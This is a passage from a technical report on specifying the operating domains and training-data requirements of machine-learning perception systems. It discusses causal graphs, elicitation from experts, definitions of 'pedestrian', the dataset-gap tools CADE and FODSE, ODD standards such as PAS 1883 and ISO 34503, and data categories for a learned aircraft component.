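where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of the variable Xᵢ. The probability of any combination of conditions is then a product of separate mechanisms. In practice, this means an interviewer can ask about one mechanism at a time, which is much easier to answer than a question about everything at once.

The most important pattern to look for is a confounder, a common cause of two variables:

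X₁ ← Z → X₂

Sunrise raises the temperature and makes birds sing, so birdsong and temperature rise together although neither affects the other. A model trained only on data about the two effects may learn to predict one from the other, and it will fail wherever the common cause is absent.

In the proposed four-step workflow, the team first identifies a mechanism and then adds it to the graph. Third, the team uses a graphical test called d-separation to find misleading paths between variables and work out what would block them. In the pattern above, taking Z into account blocks the path between X₁ and X₂, so the training data has to include Z. Finally, the team checks that the graph has no loops and that sensors can observe the necessary variables.

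Two Siemens engineers and two academic researchers tried this in three workshops in 2022. The engineers were developing a device that attaches to an electric motor and raises an alarm when the cooling fails. The original version relied on vibration, since a broken fan blade makes the motor shake. The new version would use a learned model and several sensors.

The engineers explained that a cooling fault warms the motor, which raises its surface temperature and changes its magnetic flux. Both are real effects of the fault. Vibration is different, because a mechanical fault causes vibration directly and may also reduce the airflow and so cause a cooling fault:

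vibration ← mechanical fault → reduced airflow → cooling fault

If every vibrating motor in the training data also has a cooling fault, the model can learn to treat vibration as a sign of a cooling fault. It will then raise false alarms for motors that vibrate but stay cool, and it may miss cooling faults that cause no vibration. Room temperature is a second confounder, since a sudden change can temporarily limit cooling and shift the reading of a sensor mounted outside the motor.

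The group derived three data requirements from the graph. The training data must include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault, cooling faults at different room temperatures, and realistic sensor noise. The group also concluded that the device needed an extra sensor for room temperature. The requirements don't specify how many examples to collect, but they do specify which variables must vary independently, which a list of conditions would not.

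The graph can also be wrong, but the team can test it against measurements. For example, it implies that vibration and room temperature are unrelated. If the two rise together, the engineers either left something out or described a different environment from the one the motors work in.

A similar graph would help the invented tram project. Suppose most of its night images of people on the track were taken during track works. The works are the reason people are on the track at night and also the reason they wear reflective vests, so the detector may learn to look for the vest. The domain description must therefore include people in dark clothes on the track at night.

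The workshops showed that four people could draw such a graph and derive requirements from it, but the paper leaves to future research whether a model trained on the resulting data is more robust. It also gives no rule for deciding when a graph contains enough knowledge.

### Checklists, goal models and language models

Villamizar and colleagues take a broader approach with PerSpecML, a checklist of 59 concerns grouped under system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. A requirements engineer goes through the groups in that order with the relevant people. Only a few items deal with the domain, such as the circumstances in which the system will operate and whether the data covers every situation the system will meet. A team can use the checklist to remember to ask about these things, but it doesn't help them find the answers.

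*Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a ready-made goal model for people with little experience of machine learning. The model covers the quantity, quality, management and ethics of data. Users adapt it by following two flowcharts, one for the type of problem and one for the context, and then score a dataset from 0 to 100, with 70 as the suggested pass mark.

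The tests of all these methods have been small:

| Method | Tried on | People who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve questions (Clemens-Sewall and colleagues) | No reported trial | None |
| Obstacle analysis (Bennaceur and colleagues) | Simulated braking for pedestrians | Only the researchers |
| Causal graphs (*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*) | Cooling faults in electric motors | Two engineers, two researchers |
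| Checklist (Villamizar and colleagues) | A bank-loan exercise, two finished oil-refinery projects, two new e-commerce projects | 68 course participants, then 6 practitioners, then 14 |
| Goal model (Yamani and colleagues) | Anaemia diagnosis, solar forecasting | Only the researchers |
| Language model (Balu and colleagues) | 58 safety requirements for Apollo, an open-source driving system | None; a language model did the marking |

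Peng and colleagues drew on Dey and Lee's template to develop a method of specifying labels. They applied the method to a case in automotive perception and compared it with 18 known types of labelling error.

The checklist has had by far the most users, but the studies mainly collected their opinions. Course participants rated its usefulness 3.7 out of 4 on average, and no study compared how many conditions teams found with and without it. Only six of the 68 participants thought the early version was missing anything, yet Villamizar and colleagues later added several concerns, including monitoring. They did not add domain experts to the list of people to consult until after the second study. This suggests that users' opinions are weak evidence that a checklist is complete.

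Yamani and colleagues applied their goal model to projects whose results they already knew. The anaemia project planned to film the fingertips of 100 people but filmed only 80, with too few men, fair-skinned people and people with moderate or severe anaemia. Under the goal model's rule of thumb, ten examples for each of the four classes was an acceptable minimum, so the dataset was large enough. It was still inadequate, because accuracy was poor for fair-skinned people. Applying the goal model did reveal the imbalance, but only an expert can supply the knowledge this requires, that skin colour matters when filming fingertips.

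Balu and colleagues tested whether a language model could write safety requirements, with and without access to documents such as car safety standards. Access to the documents barely changed how closely the answers resembled those of safety experts. This is weak evidence about current systems, since the model was GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025, and it also graded the answers. A more important limitation for elicitation is that each question named the weakness in the component, and some also named the triggering condition, such as moderate rain, so the model didn't have to identify it. A team could reasonably ask a newer model to suggest forgotten conditions, as long as a person who knows the line checks each suggestion, but this experiment didn't test that use.

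### How elicitation fails

Vague answers are the easiest failure to detect. If an expert says that the data should cover "varying weather", the team can ask two colleagues to separately pick out the images that fit that phrase from the same set of 50. If their selections differ, the phrase is too vague, and the interviewer should ask the expert for a unit, a limit, and the nearest case they would exclude. An answer that sounds precise can still be inadequate. In the solar forecasting project, two years of data captured the seasons well enough for one city but not for Najran, because several months were missing and the rainfall in those years was unusual.

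Experts who disagree may be answering different questions, so the team should first check whether they have the same route and time of day in mind. If they do, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues recommend SHELF, a tool that asks each expert for an estimate and for how uncertain it is. Dey and Lee (2022), in *Are We Training with The Right Data*, combine experts' confidence in training data with Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets each expert leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose one expert puts 0.7 on "the night images are adequate" and leaves 0.3 open, while another puts 0.6 on "inadequate" and leaves 0.4 open. Their beliefs conflict to the extent of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the standard rule gives

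belief in "adequate" = (0.7 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.48

The same calculation gives 0.31 for "inadequate" and leaves 0.21 open. The division removes the conflict from the result, so the team should also record the conflict of 0.42. The rule also assumes that the evidence is independent, which may not be true of two drivers from the same depot. When experts disagree about whether a dangerous condition occurs at all, keeping it in the domain is usually safer than excluding it because of the combined result.

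Tacit knowledge is knowledge that experts use but cannot state. It shows when a driver says "you just see it", or when an expert rejects a result that follows from everything they said earlier. Examples help to draw it out, while asking more questions rarely does. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues suggest showing experts cases close to the model's decision boundary and asking whether the labels are right. Before there is a model, an interviewer can ride in the cab, or play back video from it, and ask what the driver noticed each time they slowed down.

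Rare conditions that nobody present has seen are the hardest to deal with, because no one can report them from experience. *RE for Automotive Perception Systems* reports that the practitioners interviewed had trouble specifying edge cases and finding realistic scenarios. Guidewords, simulation and other operators' accident reports all help, and the team can also estimate how common an unseen condition could be. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if the drivers present have worked 8,000 shifts between them and none has seen a person lying between the rails, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 8,000 shifts. On a network that runs 100 shifts a day, that would be almost 14 people a year.

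## Defining the things the model must recognise

The domain includes the things the model has to find as well as the conditions it operates in. The team could describe the light, the weather and the track perfectly and still not know whether to label someone as a "person" when they are lying between the rails, crouching, sitting in a wheelchair, or almost hidden behind a mattress they are carrying.

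Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, call concepts "hard-to-specify" when they vary too much for anyone to define completely. Their medical example is the malignant lung tumour. Nobody can write a definition that includes every malignant tumour, whatever its shape, size and density, and excludes every benign one. A team that cannot define its central concept has therefore done nothing wrong, but it still has to tell its labellers how to label examples.

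### Where definitions run out

Delseny and colleagues try Merriam-Webster's definition of "pedestrian", "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. An engineer could write "person" in the requirement instead, which is closer to the intended meaning but very ambiguous. The dictionary then defines "person" in terms of "human". Each definition uses words that also need defining, so the process never ends.

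The dictionary definition was arguably wrong, as the white paper concedes in a footnote. A team can find such a mistake by asking whom the vehicle has to stop for. The ambiguity of "person" is harder to remove. Delseny and colleagues point out that every definition outside mathematics is ambiguous to some degree, but the problem is worse in machine learning because the specification refers to humans while the system receives only pixels.

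A more detailed definition does not help as much as one might expect. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, accept that rules can capture human categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. They then look for rules that cover as much as possible. Let F(I) be the right answer to whether image I shows a pedestrian. A sufficient condition guarantees the answer "yes", and a necessary condition holds whenever the answer is "yes":

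C_suf(I) ⇒ F(I) = yes

F(I) = yes ⇒ C_nec(I)

Their sufficient condition is that an object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing up. Their necessary condition is that it is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. A person in a wheelchair meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the rules don't settle how to classify them and the model has to rely on its examples.

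In formal logic, the sufficient condition looks like this, slightly shortened:

Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′, h)

Before a program can apply the formula to an image, it must identify which pixels form a leg, and nobody can completely define "leg" either. The definition therefore explains one unspecifiable concept using four others. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest using a wire-frame model of the body, which software can fit to an image and a human can inspect. Developers still have to train the wire frame partly from examples.

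A mannequin also meets the sufficient condition, because it has all the right parts and stands up. Salay and Czarnecki would use context to exclude it, with a rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. Such a rule is much easier to check than a definition of "human", as long as the software can recognise a shop window.

The grounding problem is more serious for a program than for a dataset, because a human labeller already knows what a leg looks like. Written instructions for labellers only have to settle the cases on which sensible people would disagree. For example, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, ask whether someone riding, carrying or standing on a bicycle is a pedestrian. The woman killed in Tempe was pushing a bicycle. The practical difficulty is finding these cases before the vehicle encounters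 them.

### Building a list of variants

In *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components*, Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019) proposed a partial specification as a substitute for the missing definition. Engineers would specify the domain concepts connected with a term such as "pedestrian" and use the result as a benchmark for finding gaps in both the dataset and the trained model. Rahimi and colleagues wanted this benchmark to be "universally accepted", which would be hard to achieve. They made the proposal in a four-page position paper, and Mona Rahimi later built and tested several versions of the idea with Hamed Barzamini and others.

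One way to define a thing the model must recognise is to list three-part statements about it, such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" or "pedestrian does jaywalking". *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification* (Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues, 2022) searched Google Books for words that often appear within four words of "pedestrian" and kept the 135 closest to it in meaning. These words produced 57 statements. Software chose each verb from the grammar of the last word, so the list also includes "pedestrian has-a motorist", which makes little sense. Still, most entries name something a person can look for in an image.

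The researchers extracted further statements, such as "woman wearing shorts", from the images in five existing datasets of pedestrians and people. Each dataset yielded some statements missing from the other four, from 6 for Caltech to 250 for CrowdHuman, so none of the five was complete. The researchers do not claim that their own list is complete, and they think that proving completeness is probably impossible.

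### Subtracting the dataset from the list

CADE, short for Concept Augmentation and Dataset Evaluation, automates the comparison. Barzamini and Rahimi applied it to two concepts, "car" and "pedestrian", in five steps:

1. **Find related words.** CADE searches Google Books, online dictionaries and a word-association site for terms connected with the concept.
2. **Collect text about each word.** It retrieves pages from Wikipedia, Britannica and the first 100 Google results for the question "What is" followed by the term.
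3. **Group the text into topics.** Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and then looks for clusters. The researchers named the larger groups by hand, for example "children" and "careless pedestrians".
4. **Describe the images.** An object detector trained on a general collection of 108,077 images lists the objects it finds in the dataset.
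5. **Subtract.** CADE searches the topics for the detected objects and reports the topics that have no match.

If F_c is the set of features found in the text and F_d the set found in the dataset, the last step is

gaps = F_c \ F_d

where the backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". (The pseudocode in the paper has the two sets the other way round, but the reported results follow this order.)

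The researchers checked three driving datasets: CityPersons with 2,975 images, EuroCity Persons with 23,892 and Caltech with 4,285.

| | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Related terms | 957 | 358 |
| Documents collected | 130,964 | 51,963 |
| Topics after merging similar ones | 920 | 452 |
| Topics missing from the datasets | 60% | 48% |
| Relevance according to the survey | 78% | 72% |

The three datasets contained nothing matching the topics on people with walking disabilities. They also lacked people who read while walking or who walk unpredictably. The missing car topics included racing cars, small cars, engine parts and most makes.

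The datasets are probably better than the percentages suggest. CADE's evidence for unpredictable walkers is a cluster containing "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion", which are terms from the mathematics of random walks. Another cluster in the pedestrian list contains "Linux" and "kmdf", because "driver" also means a type of software. No street dataset should contain these things. Barzamini and Rahimi also acknowledge that a topic may appear to be missing because the object detector failed to recognise it. The detector names objects, so it might report a book and a person but not that the person was reading while crossing the road. Some distinctions, such as whether the vehicle ahead is a Cadillac, also hardly matter for braking.

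The relevance figures, which average 75%, come from five computer science doctoral students who had no part in the research. Each survey question showed a topic with its top ten words, and the students ticked those they considered relevant to the topic. Barzamini and Rahimi argue that this requires only the common sense of an ordinary driver, which is reasonable for judging whether words belong together. But "Linux" and "kmdf" belong together, so a topic could score well in this survey and have nothing to do with pedestrians. The survey also could not reveal missing topics, since the students judged only what CADE had produced.

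### Sharpening vague attributes with language and vision models

Many teams start from a list of operating conditions with entries such as "lane markings" or "road users". These entries are too vague to check against a dataset, because a solid white line and a worn yellow zigzag are both lane markings. Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present a more recent system for this problem, FODSE (Framing ODDs as Domain Specifications for Evaluation), in *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*.

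FODSE first turns each vague attribute into a structured description that accounts for context. It does this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. FODSE then uses models that process both images and text to check which of the described variants are present in a dataset. It also uses prompt learning, which adapts a model to a task by adjusting the prompt, usually without changing the model itself. The process is semi-automated.

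On two widely used driving datasets, FODSE classified an extended set of lane-marking variants with up to 96.8% accuracy and road users with up to 97.8%. Experts who assessed the system found that it reduced ambiguity.

These figures measure how often FODSE assigns the right variant to its inputs. They are good results for that task, even though "up to" indicates the best result rather than a typical one. They do not measure whether the list of variants is complete, whether a dataset has enough examples of each, or whether a detector trained on that dataset is safe.

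A high overall accuracy can hide a failure on a rare variant. Suppose 10 of 1,000 road users in a dataset are in wheelchairs. A system that tags all ten as ordinary pedestrians and gets everyone else right is 99% accurate, but its tags show no wheelchair users in the dataset. A safety team would need the accuracy for each variant separately.

Lists of concepts to recognise are getting longer. An earlier system recognised 24 contexts such as weather and lighting, while *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) tests vision-language models on 232 concepts. But 190 of those are signs, road markings, scenery or weather, so a list like this mostly describes the setting, and a team would still have to work out the variants of "person" for itself.

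### Whether filling the gaps improves detection

The absence of wheelchair users is the best-supported gap. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues found no wheelchairs in four of the five datasets they examined. *X-World: Accessibility, Vision, and Autonomy Meet* (2021), from a different research group, describes people with disabilities as "entirely absent" from large-scale datasets at the time. It adds that a mobility aid can affect detection, for example by hiding part of the body.

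Barzamini and colleagues then tested the effect of filling this gap. They retrained a standard object detector after adding 608 images of people in wheelchairs, and tested it on 106 images it had not seen. They measured its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the labelled box by at least 50%. The score rose from 0.249 to 0.934.

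Most of that large improvement came from fewer false detections rather than from finding more people. Precision, the share of the detector's detections that were correct, rose from 0.153 to 0.764. Recall, the share of labelled people it found, rose only from 0.872 to 0.943, and for an emergency brake, missing a person is the more dangerous error. Some of the improvement in the overall score may also come from how the images were labelled. The test images had one box around the person and the wheelchair together, which the detector learned to draw only from the new images.

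The 2022 work on three-part statements repeated the test for many variants at once. The researchers added about 2,000 training images of things that CityPersons lacked, and the score rose from 0.57 to 0.71 on 841 test images. But 395 of the test images came from the same datasets as the added training images. The wheelchair experiment has the same weakness, since its training and test images came from the same two collections. In both cases, the detector may have learned the look of a new collection as well as a new kind of pedestrian. A stricter test would use images from a source not used in training.

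### The gaps in web text

A list drawn from web text also has gaps. People write about what surprises or angers them, so the number of mentions is a poor guide to what a vehicle will encounter. When Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues grouped 1.3 million tweets about pedestrians into 30 topics, two of the topics appeared to be individual news stories. One was an accident involving Uber, and the other was a collapsing bridge, with "Florida" and "university" among its top words. The study's book search covered only American English from 1500 to 2000, so it would contain very little about people looking at smartphones.

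The search word also matters. Hardly anyone would call a man asleep on the rails a pedestrian, so a search for text near "pedestrian" is unlikely to find him. A universally accepted benchmark would have the same problem, because it records what the public means by a word, and a tram also has to stop for people the public would not call pedestrians.

Language models probably share many of these gaps, since they learn largely from the same kind of text. Using one to write the list and a related one to check the images could make the gaps harder to detect, because if both models miss a variant, the subtraction gives the same result as complete coverage.

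I think these objections defeat any claim that a generated list is complete, but they do not make the list useless.

The wheelchair gap was real, and a list built from web text helped to find it. A team can also subtract in the other direction. Each item in F_d \ F_c appears in the images but not in the list, so it is a possible gap in the list.

Comparing two lists from separate sources gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. If one list has n₁ variants, the other has n₂, and m variants appear in both, then

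total ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose tram drivers name 20 variants of "person", a web search produces 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 30 / 12 = 50. The two lists together contain 38 variants, so about 12 are still missing. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but both are likely to omit the same rare cases, so the true number is probably higher.

### Defining "person" for the tram

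In the hypothetical tram project, the team merges the drivers' list, the results of the hazard session and a list from a language model. It then decides on each variant based on whether the tram has to stop for it.

| Variant | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lying between the rails | In scope | No driver has seen it, but the shift records cannot rule it out |
| Crouching | In scope | People bend down to pick up a dropped phone |
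| In a wheelchair | In scope | "Going on foot" would wrongly exclude them |
| Carrying a large object | In scope | The object may hide most of the body |
| Riding or pushing a bicycle | In scope | The tram has to stop for both, whatever traffic law calls them |
| Inside a car on the track | Out of scope | A separate function detects vehicles |
| On a poster, or a mannequin | Out of scope, but needed in the data | Braking hard for a picture could injure standing passengers |

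The entry for people in cars depends on another part of the tram, so the team records it as an assumption that somebody has to verify. The team includes posters and mannequins in the dataset as counterexamples, without a "person" label.

"On or near the track" also needs a definition. The team defines it as any position within the width that the tram sweeps, plus 0.5 metres on each side. This definition avoids the grounding problem because software can calculate the strip from the camera's position and draw it on each image. At platforms the team reduces the margin to zero, because the tram would otherwise brake for every waiting passenger. This gives people at the platform edge less protection, so the decision also belongs in the hazard analysis.

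The hardest case for the labellers is a person carrying a mattress across the track. Suppose the visible person takes up a box 0.6 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, while the person and mattress together take up one 2.0 metres wide and equally high. The usual measure of overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover:

overlap = (0.6 × 1.8) / (2.0 × 1.8) = 0.30

If the label covers only the person and the detector draws its box around both, the overlap is below 50%. The test then records a missed person and a false alarm, although the tram would have braked correctly. The team therefore writes a rule:

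> **People with objects.** Draw one box around the person and anything they are carrying, pushing or sitting in, and label it "person". Do this even if only a hand or a foot is visible. Label every pram as a person, whether or not you can see a baby or an adult. Do not label other objects that nobody is holding.

The team chose a single box for a person and anything they carry because a ladder or a mattress can enter the tram's path before the person does. The detector may therefore learn to treat a mattress as a person and brake for one dumped on the track, a drawback the team accepts. The team also has to drop any plausibility check based on height, because the box around a person carrying an upright ladder can be well over 8 feet tall.

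A labelling rule like this is part of the dataset domain because it determines what counts as an example of "person". If the team buys images from a supplier that draws separate boxes for wheelchairs and their users, the combined dataset will label wheelchair users inconsistently. The team therefore keeps its labelling rules in the same numbered document as the list of variants and sends the document to every supplier. Before the main labelling starts, two people independently label the same few hundred images, and the team writes a new rule for each kind of case they disagree on.

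## Writing the domain down as parameters, limits and dependencies

By this stage the tram team has interview notes, a hazard record, a causal graph and a list of variants of "person". It now has to combine them into a document that two readers would understand in the same way and that a program could check. The document needs parameters, the values each one can take, the combinations that are impossible or out of scope, and the expected frequency of the rest. In symbols, if parameter i takes its values from the set Vᵢ, the domain is

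Ω ⊆ V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

where × stands for every combination of values and ⊆ allows Ω to leave some combinations out. Each remaining combination ω then has a probability p(ω). Kaakai and colleagues describe aircraft domains in much the same terms. They add that a domain is often only part of the region its ranges enclose, which is why a list of ranges is not enough.

### Turning notes into parameters

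A hazard record is a good place to look for parameters because it shows why each one matters. The tram team has already taken distance and visibility from its entry about people behind a standing tram. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) formalises this step by deriving a domain's attributes from hazards and from fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes. The method records each attribute's unit, its constraint and its relation to the events it influences. A reviewer can then ask which hazard a parameter belongs to, and the team can consider dropping any parameter that belongs to none.

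Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the system, such as rain, and image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters, such as speed and altitude, describe the system itself. System health parameters specify which faults and how much wear the system should tolerate. This last group is easy to forget because it has little to do with the weather or the street. In the tram project, it would include the dirty or shifted camera that the maintainers mentioned.

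### What the main formats can express

A team can take its headings from PAS 1883, the *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* published in 2020 by BSI, the British national standards body. It divides road conditions into scenery (things that do not move), environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. It also gives units and suggested bands for many entries. For example, rain is "light" below 2.5 mm/h, "moderate" up to 7.6 mm/h, and a "cloudburst" above 100 mm/h.

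BSI requires a rainfall limit to include the measurement period and area. If 4 mm of rain falls in six minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 4 mm/h, which is moderate, but the six-minute average is 40 mm/h, which is heavy. A limit of 10 mm/h would therefore allow the tram to run through this shower under the hourly average but not under the six-minute average.

Under another of BSI's rules, a domain that lists a general attribute also includes everything beneath it in the hierarchy. A careless author who simply allows "rainfall" therefore allows cloudbursts too.

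The 2020 document leaves the format open and shows two options, a checklist and a set of structured sentences. The checklist is quick to complete, but BSI warns that it may not capture dependencies, such as allowing a vehicle on motorways only in dry weather. Structured sentences can express this: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

Neither format prevents mistakes. One of BSI's examples allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, literally a radius of less than 2 millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a curvature below 1/500 per metre, or a radius of more than 500 metres. In another example, from a trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the checklist allows "small depths only" of snow and standing water, but the corresponding sentences allow both at any depth.

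BSI's taxonomy informed ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for describing the domains of automated driving systems. The standard keeps the same three top-level groups and adds requirements for how a definition is written, including inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements and objective boundaries. It does not cover how to test or monitor the attributes. BSI has since revised its own document into guidance on applying the ISO standard (*PAS 1883:2025*).

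*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects to ISO's term "ODD taxonomy". An operational design domain (ODD) is specific to one system and changes whenever a sensor changes, whereas ISO's taxonomy lists attributes of the operational domain. This matters to the tram team because the standard can supply terms for the street but not for how a particular camera captures it. Similarly, BSI's list includes vulnerable road users as a type of traffic agent but has no entries for posture or for how much of a person is hidden, so the team would have to add these, as BSI permits.

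The six-layer model comes from PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated driving. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) lists the layers as road topology, infrastructure, temporary changes, dynamic objects, environmental conditions and digital information. PEGASUS uses them to store test scenarios in a database, with each scenario placed in a parameter space. The layers help a team notice that it has forgotten roadworks, for example, but the team still has to set the limits for each layer. Felske and colleagues needed a seventh layer, for the work process, because a farm machine's speed and path depend on the job it is doing as well as on the driving.

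Programs need a stricter description of the domain. ASAM (2025), an association that sets standards for tools used in car development, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. It consists of a data model and several exchange formats, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. ASAM's earlier concept paper required units except for pure ratios, and required the boundary to place every situation either inside or outside the domain. It made probabilities and uncertainty optional.

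Writing the domain in a strict format allows software to check it. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates a domain written in YAML into logical formulas, and a solver then looks for contradictions in the domain or checks whether a given situation falls inside it. The example is a parking assistant that needs a curved parking area more than 12 metres long. One rule excludes the combination of a bad surface (a puddle or snow) and a bad location (on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane). The solver correctly rejects a snow-covered area on the shoulder, but a snow-covered area anywhere else remains inside the domain. The solver cannot check whether the engineers intended that, so someone who knows about parking in snow still has to read the rules.

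Default values bring a similar risk. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write the ISO taxonomy in a configuration language that rejects values outside a permitted range. Lane width, for instance, must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7. The direction of travel has no default, so the engineer has to specify it. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting safety-relevant parameters explicitly, which is sensible because a reviewer cannot tell whether the engineer considered a default or overlooked it.

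The formats compare as follows:

| Format | What it can express | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PAS 1883 (2020) | A hierarchy of road attributes, many with units and bands | A fixed format for the definition |
| ISO 34503 | A similar hierarchy, with inclusions, exclusions and conditions | Procedures for testing or monitoring the attributes |
| Six-layer model | A place for each element of a traffic scenario | Limits and units, unless the team adds them |
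| OpenODD | Rules that programs can read, check and exchange | A method for organising or assessing a dataset |
| Checklist | One limit for each attribute, in a form anyone can read | Dependencies between attributes |

Whatever the format, the team has to decide how to treat conditions the document does not mention. ASAM's concept paper distinguishes a restrictive mode, in which the domain excludes anything the document does not mention, from a permissive mode, in which it includes anything the document does not exclude. The restrictive mode is safer for fog, because an operator can suspend the service, which is not possible whenever somebody is lying on the track. If the list of postures omits "lying", a restrictive document puts that person outside the domain, although the tram will still encounter them. A permissive document would include them, although nobody has checked that the detector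 can recognize them. The team therefore needs to explicitly include or exclude every entry in its taxonomy. ASAM considers a domain complete only relative to its taxonomy, because no taxonomy can list everything in the world.

### From the aircraft to the model

Kaakai and colleagues use a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly, to show how engineers narrow an operational domain to that of a learned component. They give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

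1. **Aircraft.** The full flight envelope covers every phase of flight.
2. **Subsystem.** A subsystem that uses machine learning works only during take-off, so it receives the low, slow part of the envelope.
3. **Component.** The machine-learning component consists of the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Its limits are Mach 0 to 0.4 and −1,300 to 15,000 feet.
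4. **Model.** There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above.

The last step fits the domain to the available data, which would normally be a mistake. It is acceptable here because the component's own limit stays at −1,300 feet. The document still lists the range between −1,300 feet and 0 as one that another part of the system must handle, and Kaakai and colleagues add a requirement that the model must not receive inputs from it. Some airports, including Amsterdam's, are below sea level. If the engineers had also raised the component's limit to 0, the document would no longer show this gap.

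The upper speed limit has a different problem. Heavy aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The engineers either meant to exclude these aircraft or missed a requirement. If they missed one, they would discover only in operation that the component's real domain extends to Mach 0.5. A dataset could cover the whole specified domain and still contain no take-offs between Mach 0.4 and 0.5, and checking it against the specification would not reveal the gap.

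### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues also classify data by where it lies relative to a domain. The table applies their categories to the model's domain, which covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at an extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
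| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their extremes | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data-processing error | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when the true altitude was 20,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Some corner cases are infeasible. Mach 0 and 15,000 feet are each permitted values, but they cannot occur together because no runway is that high. The combination is therefore outside the domain and also counts as an outlier.

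The table's definition of a corner case differs from the one Kaakai and colleagues state. They require "at least one" parameter to be at an extreme, which would make every edge case a corner case, yet they also describe the categories as disjoint. Elsewhere they refer to two or more parameters, and their examples fit that version. A point's category also depends on the domain. Mach 0.4 at 0 feet is a corner case for the model because both values are extremes, but it is only an edge case for the component, whose lowest altitude is −1,300 feet. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is a corner case for the component and an outlier for the model.

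The corrected definitions of edge case and corner case still miss some boundary points. Kaakai and colleagues draw the take-off region as an irregular pentagon, with a sloping side that cuts off the infeasible corner. A point halfway along that side is on the boundary, but neither its speed nor its altitude is at the end of its range, so it is neither an edge case nor a corner case. Sloping sides appear wherever the limit of one parameter depends on another, so a team with such dependencies in its domain should list test points along those boundaries separately.

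Novelty is the most worrying category. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot account for this, and it may respond as if the aircraft were in a different state. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring in operation may not detect such data. If engineers knew which feature to monitor, they would already have made it a parameter. The main defence is to identify the parameters thoroughly beforehand.

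The categories come from an industry committee, and their validation depends largely on its members agreeing and eventually on regulators. Kaakai and colleagues were still planning a process for developing and validating such a domain, and the German Aerospace Center has since proposed one for aviation.

### Describing the domain as scenarios

Altitude and speed describe a single moment. A domain that involves other moving objects may also need to describe how they move. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), outlines a doctoral project that represents the domain as a set of scenarios, each with three parts:

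s = (m, I, e)

In this report's notation, m is the motion of the vehicle that carries the system, I is the set of other moving objects (Rabe calls them intruders), and e is the environment, such as a road type and a light level of at least 500 lux. A motion model specifies where an object can be, how fast it can go and what paths it can follow. In the tram project, one scenario could be a tram approaching a stop at 15 km/h (m), a person walking out from behind a standing tram (I), and rain after dark (e).

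Logical constraints then remove combinations that make no sense. Rabe's example is a car crossing a two-lane road on a highway. Constraints keep the number of scenarios manageable. However, an engineer can easily rule out a combination that should not happen but still could. The Uber software in the Tempe accident did not account for pedestrians away from marked crossings, and a constraint could introduce the same error. For each constraint, the team should record whether physics, an enforced rule or only habit prevents the combination.

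A support function connects the scenarios to the data. For a dataset D, it can be written as

supp(s) = {d ∈ D : d is an instance of s}

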